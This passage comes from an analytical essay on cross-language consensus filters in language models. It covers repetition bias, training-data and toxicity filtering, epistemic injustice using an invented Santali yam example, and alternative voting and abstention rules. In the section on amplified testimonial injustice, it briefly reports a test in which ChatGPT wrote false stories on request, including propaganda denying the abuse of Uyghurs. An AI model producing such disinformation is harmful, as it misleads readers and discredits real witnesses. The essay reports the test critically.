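- They printed the same account's table twice. The models switched again, although nobody new had supported the claim.

In Barnett's terms, the repeated table in the third case adds no evidence, because anyone who had seen the first copy could have predicted the second. The models still gave it nearly as much weight as a second account. An article translated from English into ten languages could have a similar effect if a search tool returned all ten versions. This is conjecture, because Schuster and colleagues repeated the tables only word for word and in one language.

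Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but was usually not enough. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table, and told it to consider how credible each source was. Together these steps cut the effect of repetition by almost 80%.

Wang and colleagues tried to protect the outnumbered document by giving each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies debated their answers, and a final step combined the results. Adding support for the rival answer then hurt the lone document's answer less. The researchers also tested what happens when the larger group is wrong, by giving each of the two correct answers one document and adding up to three documents that supported the same false answer. The score fell by 46% when a single model read everything together. The debate did better but also lost accuracy.

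### How developers pick training text

Developers choose training text from billions of pages, rather than the handful that a search system chooses among. FineWeb2, a training set that the AI company Hugging Face first released in December 2024, illustrates the usual steps. One program identifies the language of each page, and another removes near-duplicates. Simple rules then discard pages that do not look like ordinary writing, for example because lines repeat or the language's most common words are missing. The developers adjust these rules for each language, since normal word lengths differ between, say, Finnish and English. FineWeb2 covers more than 1,000 languages in this way.

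Some developers go further and judge quality with a small classifier, which they train to tell text they consider good from random web pages. They score every page with it and keep the highest-scoring ones. Bettina Messmer, Vinko Sabolčec and Martin Jaggi did this for 20 of FineWeb2's languages in 2025, using examples of good text that included exam questions and instructions with answers. They kept the top 10% of pages, and a model trained on those needed about 15% as much text to match the exam score of a model trained on unselected pages.

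A classifier of this kind isn't a consensus filter, because it never compares the claims that different pages make. It doesn't check whether a page is true, either. But it could still remove single-language facts more often than others, simply because fewer pages contain them. If each page survives with probability *s*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of *k* pages survives is

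$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

With *s* at 0.1, a fact that appears on 1,000 pages is almost certain to survive, on about 100 of them. A fact that appears on five pages has a 41% chance of surviving, though the true chance depends on what those pages look like. A Wikipedia article about Meister would probably score well. A fan forum or a bare list of actors and their German voices probably would not, because it resembles neither an exam nor a lesson.

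Exam scores cannot establish whether this happens, because most exam questions cover topics that appear on many pages. A direct test would be to train one model on all the pages and another on only the selected ones, then compare them on ECLeKTic's single-language facts or BLEnD's questions about everyday life.

### Filters for toxic text

Filters that remove offensive material can also affect text about particular groups. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters for training text and three guardrails, which are programs that screen what users ask a model and what it replies. They tested all seven on sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a region of origin. The study covers only English, and the filters look for hatred, toxicity and sexual content, not falsehood.

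The table shows the share of sentences that four of the systems flagged. The word list contains sexual terms, and developers used it to clean C4, a well-known training set.

| System | Mentions of men (%) | Women (%) | Cisgender people (%) | Transgender people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Llama Guard | 19.4 | 30.1 | 21.5 | 38.1 |
| MD-Judge | 31.3 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 48.1 |
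| Qwen3Guard | 42.1 | 56.5 | 43.6 | 68.3 |

These are shares of sentences that at least one of the four training filters had already flagged, so they greatly overstate how much of all text about each group a developer would lose. The filters also disagreed. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The word list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention Central Americans, while the HateBERT classifier flagged 0.4% of them. The 99.3% rate may mean that most of these sentences came from one kind of page, such as pornography, rather than ordinary writing about the region.

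Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the training filters had flagged. That figure is probably too high for flagged text in general, because the sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Some of the mistakes would deprive a model of useful knowledge. For example, one filter flagged a plain description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so they could not measure how much knowledge such mistakes remove.

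### Unreliable text in small languages

Developers have good reasons to filter text in small languages, because much of it is far worse than typical English text. In 2022 Julia Kreutzer and colleagues published an audit of 205 collections of text from five widely used multilingual datasets, for which volunteers checked samples by hand. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in many others less than half of the sentences were acceptable. Some collections were largely in the wrong language. The problems were concentrated in languages with little text.

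The datasets in that audit are now old, and tools for identifying languages have improved. But a newer problem is harder to detect because the text is in the right language, or close to it. Machine translation lets people add articles to a Wikipedia edition whose language they cannot read. In a small edition, a few such contributors can outnumber the fluent ones. Kenneth Wehr, who looked after the Greenlandic edition, found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of it, often with machine translation. He asked for the edition to be closed, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed in 2025.

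Bad Wikipedia articles in small languages can lead to more bad articles. Wikipedia is one of the main sources of text in many of these languages, so a model trained on the bad articles will produce worse translations, which people may then paste into new articles.

Removing articles translated from English loses little local knowledge, since they mostly repeat the original. It could also help a correct minority answer. Suppose an English article contains a mistake about Greenland and machine translation has copied it into 20 small editions. A filter that counts languages would count 21 in favour of the mistake, although all of them depend on one article. If developers discard the translations first, the filter would count only English against a correct Danish or Greenlandic source.

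Fluent speakers also write things that a developer should discard. While building WALDO, Ki and colleagues found an edit to Korean Wikipedia in which someone predicted that an arrangement in Belarus would not last, because Russia reportedly planned to annex the country by 2030. They excluded it as speculation. Such a prediction may well appear in only one language, as the article about Tobias Meister does. A filter that counted how many languages repeat a claim would treat the two alike, even though a reader can check Meister's work against a film's German credits but must wait until the date arrives to check the forecast.

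## Whether discarding a correct minority answer is an epistemic injustice

When a consensus filter discards the correct German answer about Brad Pitt's voice actor, it does little harm to German speakers, who can look up the name and are taken seriously elsewhere. The loss seems worse when the correct answer comes from a people whom schools and officials have long ignored. Some philosophers and AI researchers would call this an epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. However, most definitions of the term refer to a hearer's attitude towards a speaker, and counting votes involves no such attitude.

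An invented example helps test whether the term fits. About seven million people speak Santali, mostly in eastern India, and most of them are Santals, one of the country's indigenous peoples. Suppose some Santals eat a wild yam that makes people ill unless they first soak it for three days. A few have written about this online in Santali, and nobody has in any other language. A developer asks a model in twelve languages how long to soak the yam. In Santali it answers "three days". In seven other languages it answers "overnight", a guess based on recipes for dried beans, and in the remaining four it says it does not know. The filter returns "overnight" by seven votes to one.

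### What philosophers mean by epistemic injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, describes hearers who give a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts a Black man, Tom Robinson, of raping a white girl. Whoever beat the girl led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty because prejudice has shaped how they see him as a witness.

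In what Fricker calls the central case, the prejudice concerns the speaker's social identity and also harms him in other parts of life, such as work, education and politics. Other testimonial injustices are narrower. If a journal's referees have a dogmatic dislike of a research method, they wrong the scientists who use it, but the prejudice does not harm those scientists in other settings, such as in court.

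Hermeneutical injustice concerns concepts instead of credibility. Fricker's later essay *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance* describes Carmita Wood, an American woman who struggled to explain her distressing experience at work in the late 1960s because nobody had yet named sexual harassment. Wood and other women found the phrase by talking together. In other cases, people understand their own experience well and lack only words that outsiders share. These gaps are unjust because some groups have not had a fair chance to contribute to the concepts that everyone uses.

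Kristie Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011) starts from the fact that speakers depend on their audience. Dotson uses the term "testimonial quieting" for cases where an audience fails to recognise a speaker as someone who knows. In "testimonial smothering", speakers hold back what they know because they expect the audience to misunderstand or ignore it.

In 2012, Gaile Pohlhaus added the concept of willful hermeneutical ignorance, in which members of dominant groups "continue to misunderstand and misinterpret the world" even though marginalised people have worked out concepts that make sense of their lives (quoted in Concept Cartography's entry *willful hermeneutical ignorance*). Dotson (2012), in *A Cautionary Tale*, calls the resulting harm contributory injustice, in which hearers keep using their own inadequate concepts and so block what others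 could contribute. Donnelly, in *Epistemic Injustice in White Academic Feminism*, accuses white feminist academics of treating the work of women of colour this way.

| Kind of wrong | When the vote on the yam would qualify |
|---|---|
| Testimonial injustice | If prejudice against Santals explains why their answer counts for so little |
| Hermeneutical injustice | Hardly ever, since any language can express "three days" |
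| Testimonial quieting | If the people responsible for the filter do not see Santali speakers as likely to know |
| Willful hermeneutical ignorance, contributory injustice | If those people could learn to interpret Santali answers properly and refuse |

Hermeneutical injustice would fit better if the answer were a Santali word that the filter could not match because no other language has an equivalent. Even then, Fricker has in mind experiences that people need others to understand, such as harassment or stalking. Khanna and Li use the term more loosely. For example, they include a model that struggles to discuss science in isiZulu because its isiZulu training text has no words for dinosaurs or evolution. That is a serious handicap for a pupil in Durban, but it isn't a failure to understand something about the pupil's own life.

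Dotson's 2012 paper also defines a broader idea, epistemic exclusion, as an infringement on a person's agency as a knower that reduces her ability to take part in a community of knowledge. This definition doesn't mention attitudes. The vote reduces a Santali writer's ability to affect what people learn from the model, but it is harder to say whether that counts as an infringement, since a good editor also reduces the influence of careless writers.

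### The argument step by step

The case against the filter has five steps:

1. Three days is the right answer, and Santali speakers are competent to give it.
2. The filter rejects their answer because other languages do not agree with it.
3. The lack of agreement reflects how little people have written about the yam in those languages, not evidence for a shorter soak.
4. Injustice towards Santals helps to explain why so little text exists.
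5. Rejecting the answer therefore wrongs Santali speakers as knowers.

The second step is true of the example, although the Santali answer lost because of a guess shared by seven languages, not because of the lack of an answer in the other four. The final step is the most doubtful, because the first four could also be true of an unlucky accident.

### Correct answers and competent speakers

A developer seldom knows which answer is correct, so it would be odd if the injustice of discarding an answer depended only on whether it was correct. In Fricker's account, a hearer has a duty to match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is telling the truth. A jury that ignores good evidence for a witness's honesty because he is Black wrongs him even if he turns out to be mistaken.

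A correct answer can also lose the vote without anyone being wronged. If the model had read nothing about the yam in Santali and had produced "three days" by luck, the vote would have discarded a guess rather than somebody's knowledge. Diskind and colleagues' experiment on voting across languages probably included many such guesses, so the number of correct answers that lost is a poor measure of how many people suffered an injustice.

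Competence depends on the question, too. Santals who eat the yam know better than anyone how long they soak it. They may be less sure that two days would be too short, since people who have always waited three days have had no reason to try two. And because outsiders and machine translation produce much of the text in some small languages, a page in Santali may not record what a Santal said.

### What the developer could have known

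The seven matching answers contain no evidence about the yam, but the developer sees only that one language disagrees with seven. Suppose the developer looks back at 1,000 questions with this pattern and finds that the lone answer was right on 100. Giving a lone answer a 10% chance of being right then matches the evidence, as Fricker requires.

Now suppose that 100 of the questions concerned the place where people speak the lone language, and that the lone answer was right on 70 of those but on only 30 of the other 900. For a question about a yam in eastern India, the evidence now supports giving the Santali answer a 70% chance of being right. A developer who has these figures and still treats every lone answer alike is ignoring evidence, while one who had no way to get them has made an honest mistake.

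Fricker would not call an honest mistake an injustice. She imagines a philosopher who looks up a man online and finds his name under medical sciences. When he criticises a theory in ethics, the philosopher's own field, she gives his view less weight than a colleague's, not knowing that he is an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker regards this as an innocent error, and says much the same even if the philosopher's search was hopelessly careless, because a stupid mistake does not insult the man as a knower. By that standard, a developer who never considered how voting affects local facts may have engineered the system badly without committing an injustice.

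Fricker concedes that this is largely a point about terminology, and that others may call innocent errors a weak form of testimonial injustice. How long the error stays innocent matters more in practice. By late 2026 Diskind and colleagues had shown that correct answers often lose a vote. A developer who has read this work and still does not check whether the filter discards correct Santali answers has less excuse than the philosopher, who presumably would have listened more carefully once she learned where the man worked.

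### Injustice without a prejudiced hearer

Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2012 that fair-minded people can take part in an epistemic injustice. Hearers reasonably treat standard grammar as a sign of education, and education as a sign of competence. If a society has denied some groups a decent education, hearers will give their members less credibility, even without prejudice against them. Anderson locates this injustice in the structure of society, so institutions have to correct it.

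Agreement between languages resembles standard grammar in this respect. It is usually a good sign that an answer is true, but Santali speakers have had less chance to get it for their answers, because someone would first have to write about their yams in Hindi, English or French. This argument is the most promising way to reach the fifth step, since it doesn't require prejudice in the developer or the rule. Fricker seems open to it. In a talk listed in the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, she credited Anderson with extending the concept of testimonial injustice from exchanges between individuals to structures. She had already allowed in her 2007 chapter that power can work without anyone exercising it, as when a group tends not to vote although nobody in particular excludes it.

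Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*, accepts that institutions have to change but doubts that this is enough, because a purely structural remedy that gives people no reason to rethink their habits may be ineffective and even lack legitimacy. Software is an easier case in one way, because a program will apply a higher weight to Santali whether or not anyone approves. But somebody has to choose the weight and defend it when it lets in a mistake, and a team that considers Santali text noise is unlikely to do either well.

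Prejudice may also enter through the votes themselves. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses the term "amplified testimonial injustice" for cases where a model absorbs prejudice from its training text and repeats it to a huge audience. Its evidence is a 2023 test in which ChatGPT complied with 80 of NewsGuard's 100 requests for false stories. In one reply, ChatGPT wrote propaganda denying the abuse of Uyghurs in Chinese detention camps, which contradicts many eyewitnesses. The test shows that the model would spread such claims on request, but not that it would discount Uyghur witnesses if a user asked a neutral question.

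Models can favour some groups even when nobody can trace the preference to the developers. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, trained 38 models on 19 datasets to judge how positive Bengali text is, then compared their scores for similar sentences about different groups. Male identities scored significantly higher in 61% of the models and female ones in 24%. The split between Muslim and Hindu identities was also 61% to 24%, and half the models favoured Bangladeshi identities over Indian ones.

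Das and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the models' preferences and the backgrounds of the people who made the datasets, most of whom were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi. With so few datasets and such similar makers, the test could easily have missed a link. The models also rated sentiment rather than credibility. Still, the results make it risky to infer from the good intentions of a model's builders that its votes are free of prejudice.

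### Why some languages have so little text

Anderson's argument applies to the yam example only if injustice helped cause the lack of Santali text. This is plausible because most schools in the region have taught Santal children in Bengali, Hindi or Odia, so many fluent speakers have had little practice writing their own language.

Khanna and Li claim that colonial rule and its aftermath explain why so many widely spoken languages are nearly absent from the internet, but their measurements are narrower. They scored each language's vitality by combining its number of speakers with its official and social status, and its digital presence by combining its presence in web pages, Wikipedia, language archives, and AI datasets and models. On their map, much of Africa has less digital presence than its languages' vitality would predict, and much of Europe has more.

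The map shows that the number of speakers does not determine how much text a language has online. It cannot show why, because the data do not measure colonial history, income, literacy or internet access, which tend to occur together. The size of the neglected group is also uncertain. Khanna and Li's two high-vitality groups contain 60% of languages, but their stated cut-off is the median, and no more than half of languages can lie above it.

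Javanese, the leading example, has little presence online partly because many of its speakers write in Indonesian. Nationalists opposed to Dutch rule chose Indonesian as the common language in the 1920s, although far more people spoke Javanese. The choice was fair to smaller ethnic groups because it did not favour the largest one, but it has probably left less text in Javanese.

A language can also have little text for reasons that involve no injustice. A community of 2,000 people will write less than one of 200 million however well everyone treats it, and some communities prefer to pass on knowledge by speech. Giving each language one vote would still put these communities' local facts at risk. Tobias Meister lost the invented vote even though no injustice against German speakers explains why other languages have so little text about dubbing.

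This result is compatible with Anderson's approach. When an employer rejects applicants for poor grammar, the test is the same for everyone, but rejecting a person who was denied schooling is different from rejecting one who was lazy at school. Similarly, a filter could contribute to an injustice by discarding the Santali answer but merely make a mistake by discarding the German one. The developer may have good reason to fix both errors, but only the Santali speakers could complain that the filter had added to an existing wrong.

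### Whose word the filter rejects

A model's answer is not anyone's testimony in the ordinary sense, because the filter receives text that a model produced from thousands of pages, rather than a statement from a Santal person. If the model is not a knower, discarding its answer cannot wrong it.

Fricker counts writing as a form of testimony, so the Santals who wrote about the yam did testify. Filtering their page out of the training data because no other language repeats the claim comes close to refusing to believe them. Taking a vote over a model's answers rejects their testimony less directly, since the model may have blended their page with others and kept no record of who wrote what.

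Khanna and Li go too far when they argue that a model treats Swahili speakers as less reliable if it processes their requests worse than English ones. A model that misreads a sentence has not judged whether to believe it, just as a person who mishears a speaker over a bad telephone line has not called the speaker a liar.

A clearer case of testimonial injustice could come later, between people. Suppose a visitor reads a model's answer that the yam needs to soak overnight, and a Santal neighbour then tells him it needs three days. If he trusts the model over the neighbour, a real speaker has lost credibility. Kay and colleagues describe this pattern, in which people give an algorithm too much credibility and a person or group too little. The visitor may have no prejudice, and trusting a system that is usually right may be reasonable, so the wrong would again be structural.

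The neighbour would find it even harder to object if the answer had entered a database. Developers sometimes connect a model to a database of facts to make it more accurate, and Kraft and Soulier note in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof* that people often assume this makes models more trustworthy and objective. Someone who finds "overnight" in the database sees a recorded fact and no sign that the only people who eat the yam disagree.

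Santali writers might eventually stop publishing what they know, which would resemble Dotson's testimonial smothering. Khanna and Li describe a related loop, in which models' poor performance in a language discourages people from using it online, leaving less text for the next model. They acknowledge that their data come from a single point in time, so we can't tell whether the gaps are growing.

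### A filter that helps most people

The filter's defenders can reply that it treats languages equally by giving each one vote, and that it helps the people it supposedly wrongs. In Diskind and colleagues' experiment, voting raised accuracy even on single-language facts, and using many languages helped Hindi users more than English users.

A filter can therefore reduce one kind of unfairness while causing another. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) defines language modelling bias as "uneven per-language performance under similar test conditions". By that measure, a vote that helps Hindi speakers more than English speakers reduces bias, even if it discards facts recorded only in Hindi. The definition compares how well a system serves people who ask in each language, but does not cover whose knowledge the answers contain.

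Helm and others have also argued that this bias is an epistemic injustice. As Khanna and Li summarise the concern, systems work precisely for dominant groups' languages but handle other communities' concepts poorly. For example, Swahili uses different words for raw and cooked rice, so a translator that works from the single English word can produce a sentence praising the taste of raw rice. Such errors are easy to document and show that a system handles a language badly, but further argument is needed to show that it wrongs the speakers as knowers. Most people would just find the rice error funny, though an error in an asylum application would be serious.

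A similar tension affects what Kay and colleagues call access injustice, in which people receive worse information because of who they are. Their multilingual example comes from a 2023 study by Kazenwadel and Steinert, who asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in particular airstrikes. For a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish fighters, the model gave lower death counts on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes, it gave higher counts in Arabic than in Hebrew.

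The study measured differences between answers. Kay and colleagues attribute such differences to developers' neglect of less-supported languages, but neglect does not explain these results well. Turkish has far more online text than Kurmanji, yet Turkish speakers received the lower count. The model may have repeated what people on each side write. A vote across languages would remove the difference and give users equal access to the same answer, but if that answer was wrong, those who had previously received the right one would be worse off.

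Kay and colleagues' working definition of truth suggests a better test than counting languages. They accept a statement as true if people can verify it with adequate evidence, or if it has "a robust consensus between relevant social groups". For the yam, the relevant group is the people who prepare and eat it, so agreement across seven languages whose speakers have never seen one is not such a consensus.

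It is still open whether Santali speakers could reasonably accept the filter. Suppose a Santali speaker asks the model 100 questions, 90 on general matters and ten on local ones. If the filter raises accuracy on the general questions from 50% to 65% and lowers it on the local ones from 60% to 40%, the speaker gains 13 or 14 correct answers and loses two. Many people would accept that trade if nothing better were available. But they would have good reason to object if the developer could preserve the local answers while keeping most of the gain, and chose not to because few customers speak Santali. The complaint of injustice is strongest in that case, because the developer would knowingly leave an existing disadvantage in place to save a small cost.

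The objection is stronger when more depends on the answer. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker argues that citizens are not free unless they get a fair hearing when they contest wrongful treatment, so police, juries and complaints panels need to guard against testimonial injustice. A government office that used a filtered model to assess complaints about land or pollution would owe Santali speakers much more care than a recipe website does. High average accuracy would be a poor defence if the model's mistakes kept affecting the same people.

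### Knowledge that a community keeps to itself

Some communities do not want outsiders or AI companies to have their knowledge. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for Indigenous Data Governance (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in response to the open data movement, which encourages researchers to share as much as possible. Under the principle of authority to control, Santals could decide that a model should not describe their yam, perhaps because publicity would attract commercial collectors.

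A model that lacked the answer for this reason would wrong nobody. Fricker begins her essay on ignorance by noting that not knowing something is often harmless and sometimes right, as with intimate details that are none of our business. She also cites Cynthia Townley's argument that cooperation between knowers can depend on leaving others ignorant of things they should not know.

This limits what a community, or others on its behalf, can demand, but it does not excuse the vote. Nobody's wishes played a part in rejecting the Santali answer, and the filter replaced it with a false one that could make people ill. If the developer deleted the Santali pages at the community's request and changed nothing else, the model would probably answer "overnight" in Santali too. To respect the request without misleading anyone, the developer would also have to make the model decline to answer.

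The right to withhold knowledge can conflict with the right to be heard. A Santali blogger may want the world to know about the yam, while village elders want to keep it private. Testimonial injustice wrongs a particular speaker, whereas the CARE principles give authority to a people as a whole, and seven million Santali speakers will not all agree about what to share.

Khanna and Li recommend data trusts, bodies through which speakers would govern how developers collect, use and profit from text in their language. Such a trust could settle some of these disputes if speakers accepted it as their representative. It would have more control over new recordings and documents than over web pages that developers have already copied.

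## Rules that could keep a correct minority answer, and the errors they let in

A developer could keep the Santali answer about the yam by accepting every answer that appears in only one language, but that rule would also accept every mistake that appears in only one language. A better rule needs evidence about which of these answers to trust. It could use each source's past record, how voters expect others to answer, the topic of the question, or the judgement of people who speak the language.

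### Weighting answers by reliability

Suppose that voters choose independently between two answers, and that a developer knows the probability *p* that each voter is right. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) explains, that the most accurate rule gives each vote the weight

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of 0. One who does worse than chance gets a negative weight, so the vote counts against the answer it names.

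A local source that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94. Eleven sources that are each right 55% of the time have a weight of 0.20 each, or 2.21 together, so the local source outvotes them even if they all agree. The margin is narrow, though. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the local source is right in only 68% of such disputes, and that figure falls quickly if the developer has overestimated its reliability:

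| True reliability of the local source | Chance it is right against eleven sources at 55% | Against eleven sources at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 18% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 70% | 20% | 3% |

A developer who assumes the local source is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 80%, will side with it and be wrong in 69% of these disputes. A small error in estimating the other sources' accuracy matters just as much. If they are right 60% of the time instead of 55%, the local source has to be right about 99% of the time before its answer is more likely to be correct than theirs.

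The calculation also assumes that the eleven sources make independent mistakes, but language models' mistakes are correlated. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors coincide most among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Although there was nothing to know, some pairs of models gave answers with correlations as high as 0.35. Allowing for correlation helps the minority answer. At 0.29, the figure from the mythology questions, eleven votes carry about as much information as 2.8 independent ones, so the local source would need to be right only about 64% of the time.

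With more than two possible answers, the standard formula can make a shared mistake harder to overturn. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best weight for *K* options as

$$w = \log\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

With four options, the local source's weight rises to 4.04 and that of each 55% source to 1.30, so any four of the eleven can outvote it by agreeing. Agreement is strong evidence when mistakes are independent, because they seldom land on the same wrong option. In the dubbing example, however, the wrong answers coincide because Manfred Lehmann is the obvious guess, and the formula would only make that answer look more certain. The remedy is to measure each language's reliability on similar local questions and give no weight to any language that does no better than chance on them.

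### Few checked answers

Reliability is hard to measure where few people have checked the answers. A source that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of answering five checked questions correctly. Its measured reliability is then 100%, its weight is infinite, and no number of other sources can outvote it. A common remedy is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake to every record, which reduces this source's weight to 1.79. But a good local source would then need nine correct checks in a row before it could outvote the eleven sources at 55%. A 95% source gets nine in a row right 63% of the time, and an 80% source does so 13% of the time.

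Capping the weights is another safeguard. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) compares bounded weights with the optimal ones, which it says can cause problems in practice. But any cap below 2.21 would let the eleven sources at 55% outvote the 95% source whenever they all agreed against it.

When no checked answers exist, a developer may be tempted to judge sources by how often they agree with the rest. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) studies judges who rate experts in this way. If an expert is right with probability *p* and a judge with probability *q*, on a two-option question they agree with probability

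$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose sources in other languages are right about local matters only 30% of the time. They will agree with a minority-language source that is right 95% of the time on only 32% of questions. A developer who mistakes that agreement rate for the minority source's accuracy will give the best source a negative weight.

Ai and colleagues avoid the worst of this by assuming that every voter does at least as well as chance. They estimated the reliability of four models from how often the models agreed with each other, without an answer key. Weighting the votes by these estimates gave 90.4% accuracy on the MMLU exam, compared with 89.3% for equal votes. On about 14,000 questions where at least two of the models had chosen the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%, which still left about three in four wrong. The voters were different models rather than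 one model answering in different languages.

A model's own confidence is easier to obtain, and it preserved some local knowledge in Resck and colleagues' soft consensus. But it may fail in small languages. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), Aya-13B was prompted to rate its confidence and gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question in low-resource languages.

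### Answers that are more popular than expected

Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, but many Americans think it is Philadelphia. Those who know the correct answer usually also know that others will say Philadelphia. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this awareness to find the correct answer without any record of who is reliable. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

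In the yam question, "three days" gets one vote from the eight languages that gave an answer, or 12.5%. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of answers will be "three days" when asked in each of the seven languages where it says "overnight", and 20% when asked in Santali. The average prediction is 6.9%, so "three days" is more popular than predicted and wins. This depends on the model predicting in Santali that its answer will be uncommon. If it instead predicts that 80% of answers will match its own, the average rises to 14.4% and "overnight" wins.

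With human voters, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote over 490 questions. The reduction was 48% for questions about state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. An experiment with art professionals resembles the problem of shared defaults. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had allowed for the fact that expensive works are rare, and the majority vote counted that fact once for every voter. The rule needed only about 25% of the votes to accept a high price, instead of 50%.

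Researchers have tried the rule on language models, with poor results. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues polled five open models 25 times each on questions of fact, common sense and forecasting, and found no consistent gain. The models could predict other models' answers much better than they could tell which answers were true, but few of them both knew the truth and expected to be outnumbered. On 35 expert-level questions, the opposite of the rule's answer was right 80% of the time, but in an appendix, the paper contradicts this and reports that the rule brought large gains on those questions. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code-review items, and the rule was about one point less accurate than a majority vote.

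Ai and colleagues prove that the rule has a smaller expected advantage than majority voting when voters are independent and better than chance. This is expected, since majorities of such voters are usually right and the rule is meant for cases where the majority is wrong. None of these experiments polled one model in several languages, so the rule could still work for facts found in only one language. To find out, a developer would have to ask the model, in each language, how it would answer in the others, and then test the rule on questions with known answers.

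Even if those predictions were good, a dozen languages is very few voters. The proof that the rule works relies on large crowds, in which one person's mistake hardly changes the percentages. Among eight voters, a translation error in a single language also gets 12.5% of the vote, and it would win just as "three days" did, because nobody predicted it.

A related method, peer prediction, has done better in training. It rewards a model for answers that help predict other models' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that it restored most of the truthfulness a model had lost through malicious training. But a fact that a model can recall in only one language would probably earn little reward, because it does not help predict the model's answers in other languages.

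### Choosing an expert language

Diskind and colleagues let a model choose its language by reasoning about where a fact came from. Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *Language Specific Knowledge*, chose the language from test results instead. They took between 5,000 and 8,000 questions with known answers from each of three datasets, grouped them by topic, and had nine small and medium-sized models answer each question in 16 languages. The language with the highest accuracy in a group became that group's expert language. They then matched each new question to the most similar group, and the model reasoned in that group's expert language.

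On questions about national customs, this method was 10.4% more accurate in relative terms than the best alternative and 63.4% more accurate than a majority vote across all 16 languages. On BLEnD, it beat the majority vote by only 1.8%. It also beat always using English by 23.6%, but did no better than always using the model's best language.

Some of the gain over English probably has little to do with knowledge. Gemma 3 12B scored 24% on BLEnD in English, about chance level with four options, and 51% when it chose its own languages. A model of that size should know more in English than that score suggests, so it may have failed to answer in the required format.

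The choice of experts also looks partly accidental. For a group of questions about Chinese customs, the expert language was Italian, Portuguese, Russian or Chinese, depending on the model. With 5,000 questions in 12 groups, each language's score in a group rests on about 400 answers. If 16 languages were equally good and their errors were independent, the top scorer would still beat the average by about four percentage points by chance. Accuracy tended to fall when Agarwal and colleagues used more and smaller groups, which fits this explanation.

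A simpler rule would always use the local language, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, models tended to do better in the local language even though their English was stronger. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) found that translating questions into English helped with general knowledge, while the original language was usually better for knowledge specific to that language. But *Do You Know About My Nation?*, which covered nine countries and seven languages, often found more cultural knowledge in English than in a country's dominant language. In *NaijaFacts* (2026), models answered 11.2% of questions about Nigeria correctly in Yorùbá, nine percentage points lower than in English, so a developer who always used Yorùbá for such questions would get roughly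 half as many right answers as with English.

Missing languages are another problem. When Agarwal and colleagues tried matching each country to its main language, questions about Assam went to English and those about Ethiopia to Arabic, because their 16 languages included neither Assamese nor Amharic. Santali was also missing, and adding it would require thousands of checked answers from Santali speakers.

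Relying on one language also lets in that language's false beliefs, such as the Korean one about electric fans, which a vote would reject.

### Abstaining

A system that can't tell which answer is right may do better to give none. Feng and colleagues had a model answer a question, then comment on its answer in three languages related to the one the user wrote in. The model read the comments, decided whether the answer was true, and withheld it if not. The researchers scored a decision as correct if the model gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one.

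On exam questions in seven languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali, GPT-4 made the correct decision 67.8% of the time when it wrote its comments in related languages, compared with 61.3% when it wrote them all in the language of the question and 63.1% when it used random languages. Comments in related languages contradicted one another more often, and the model's decisions were most accurate when the comments conflicted. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The questions were translated from English, so the results provide little evidence about local facts.

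This method can become another consensus filter for such facts. A model that commented on the yam answer in Hindi, Bengali and Odia would draw on languages in which nobody has written about the yam. It might well reject "three days" as false and withhold it. The user would at least not get "overnight" as the answer, and could still ask someone who eats the yam.

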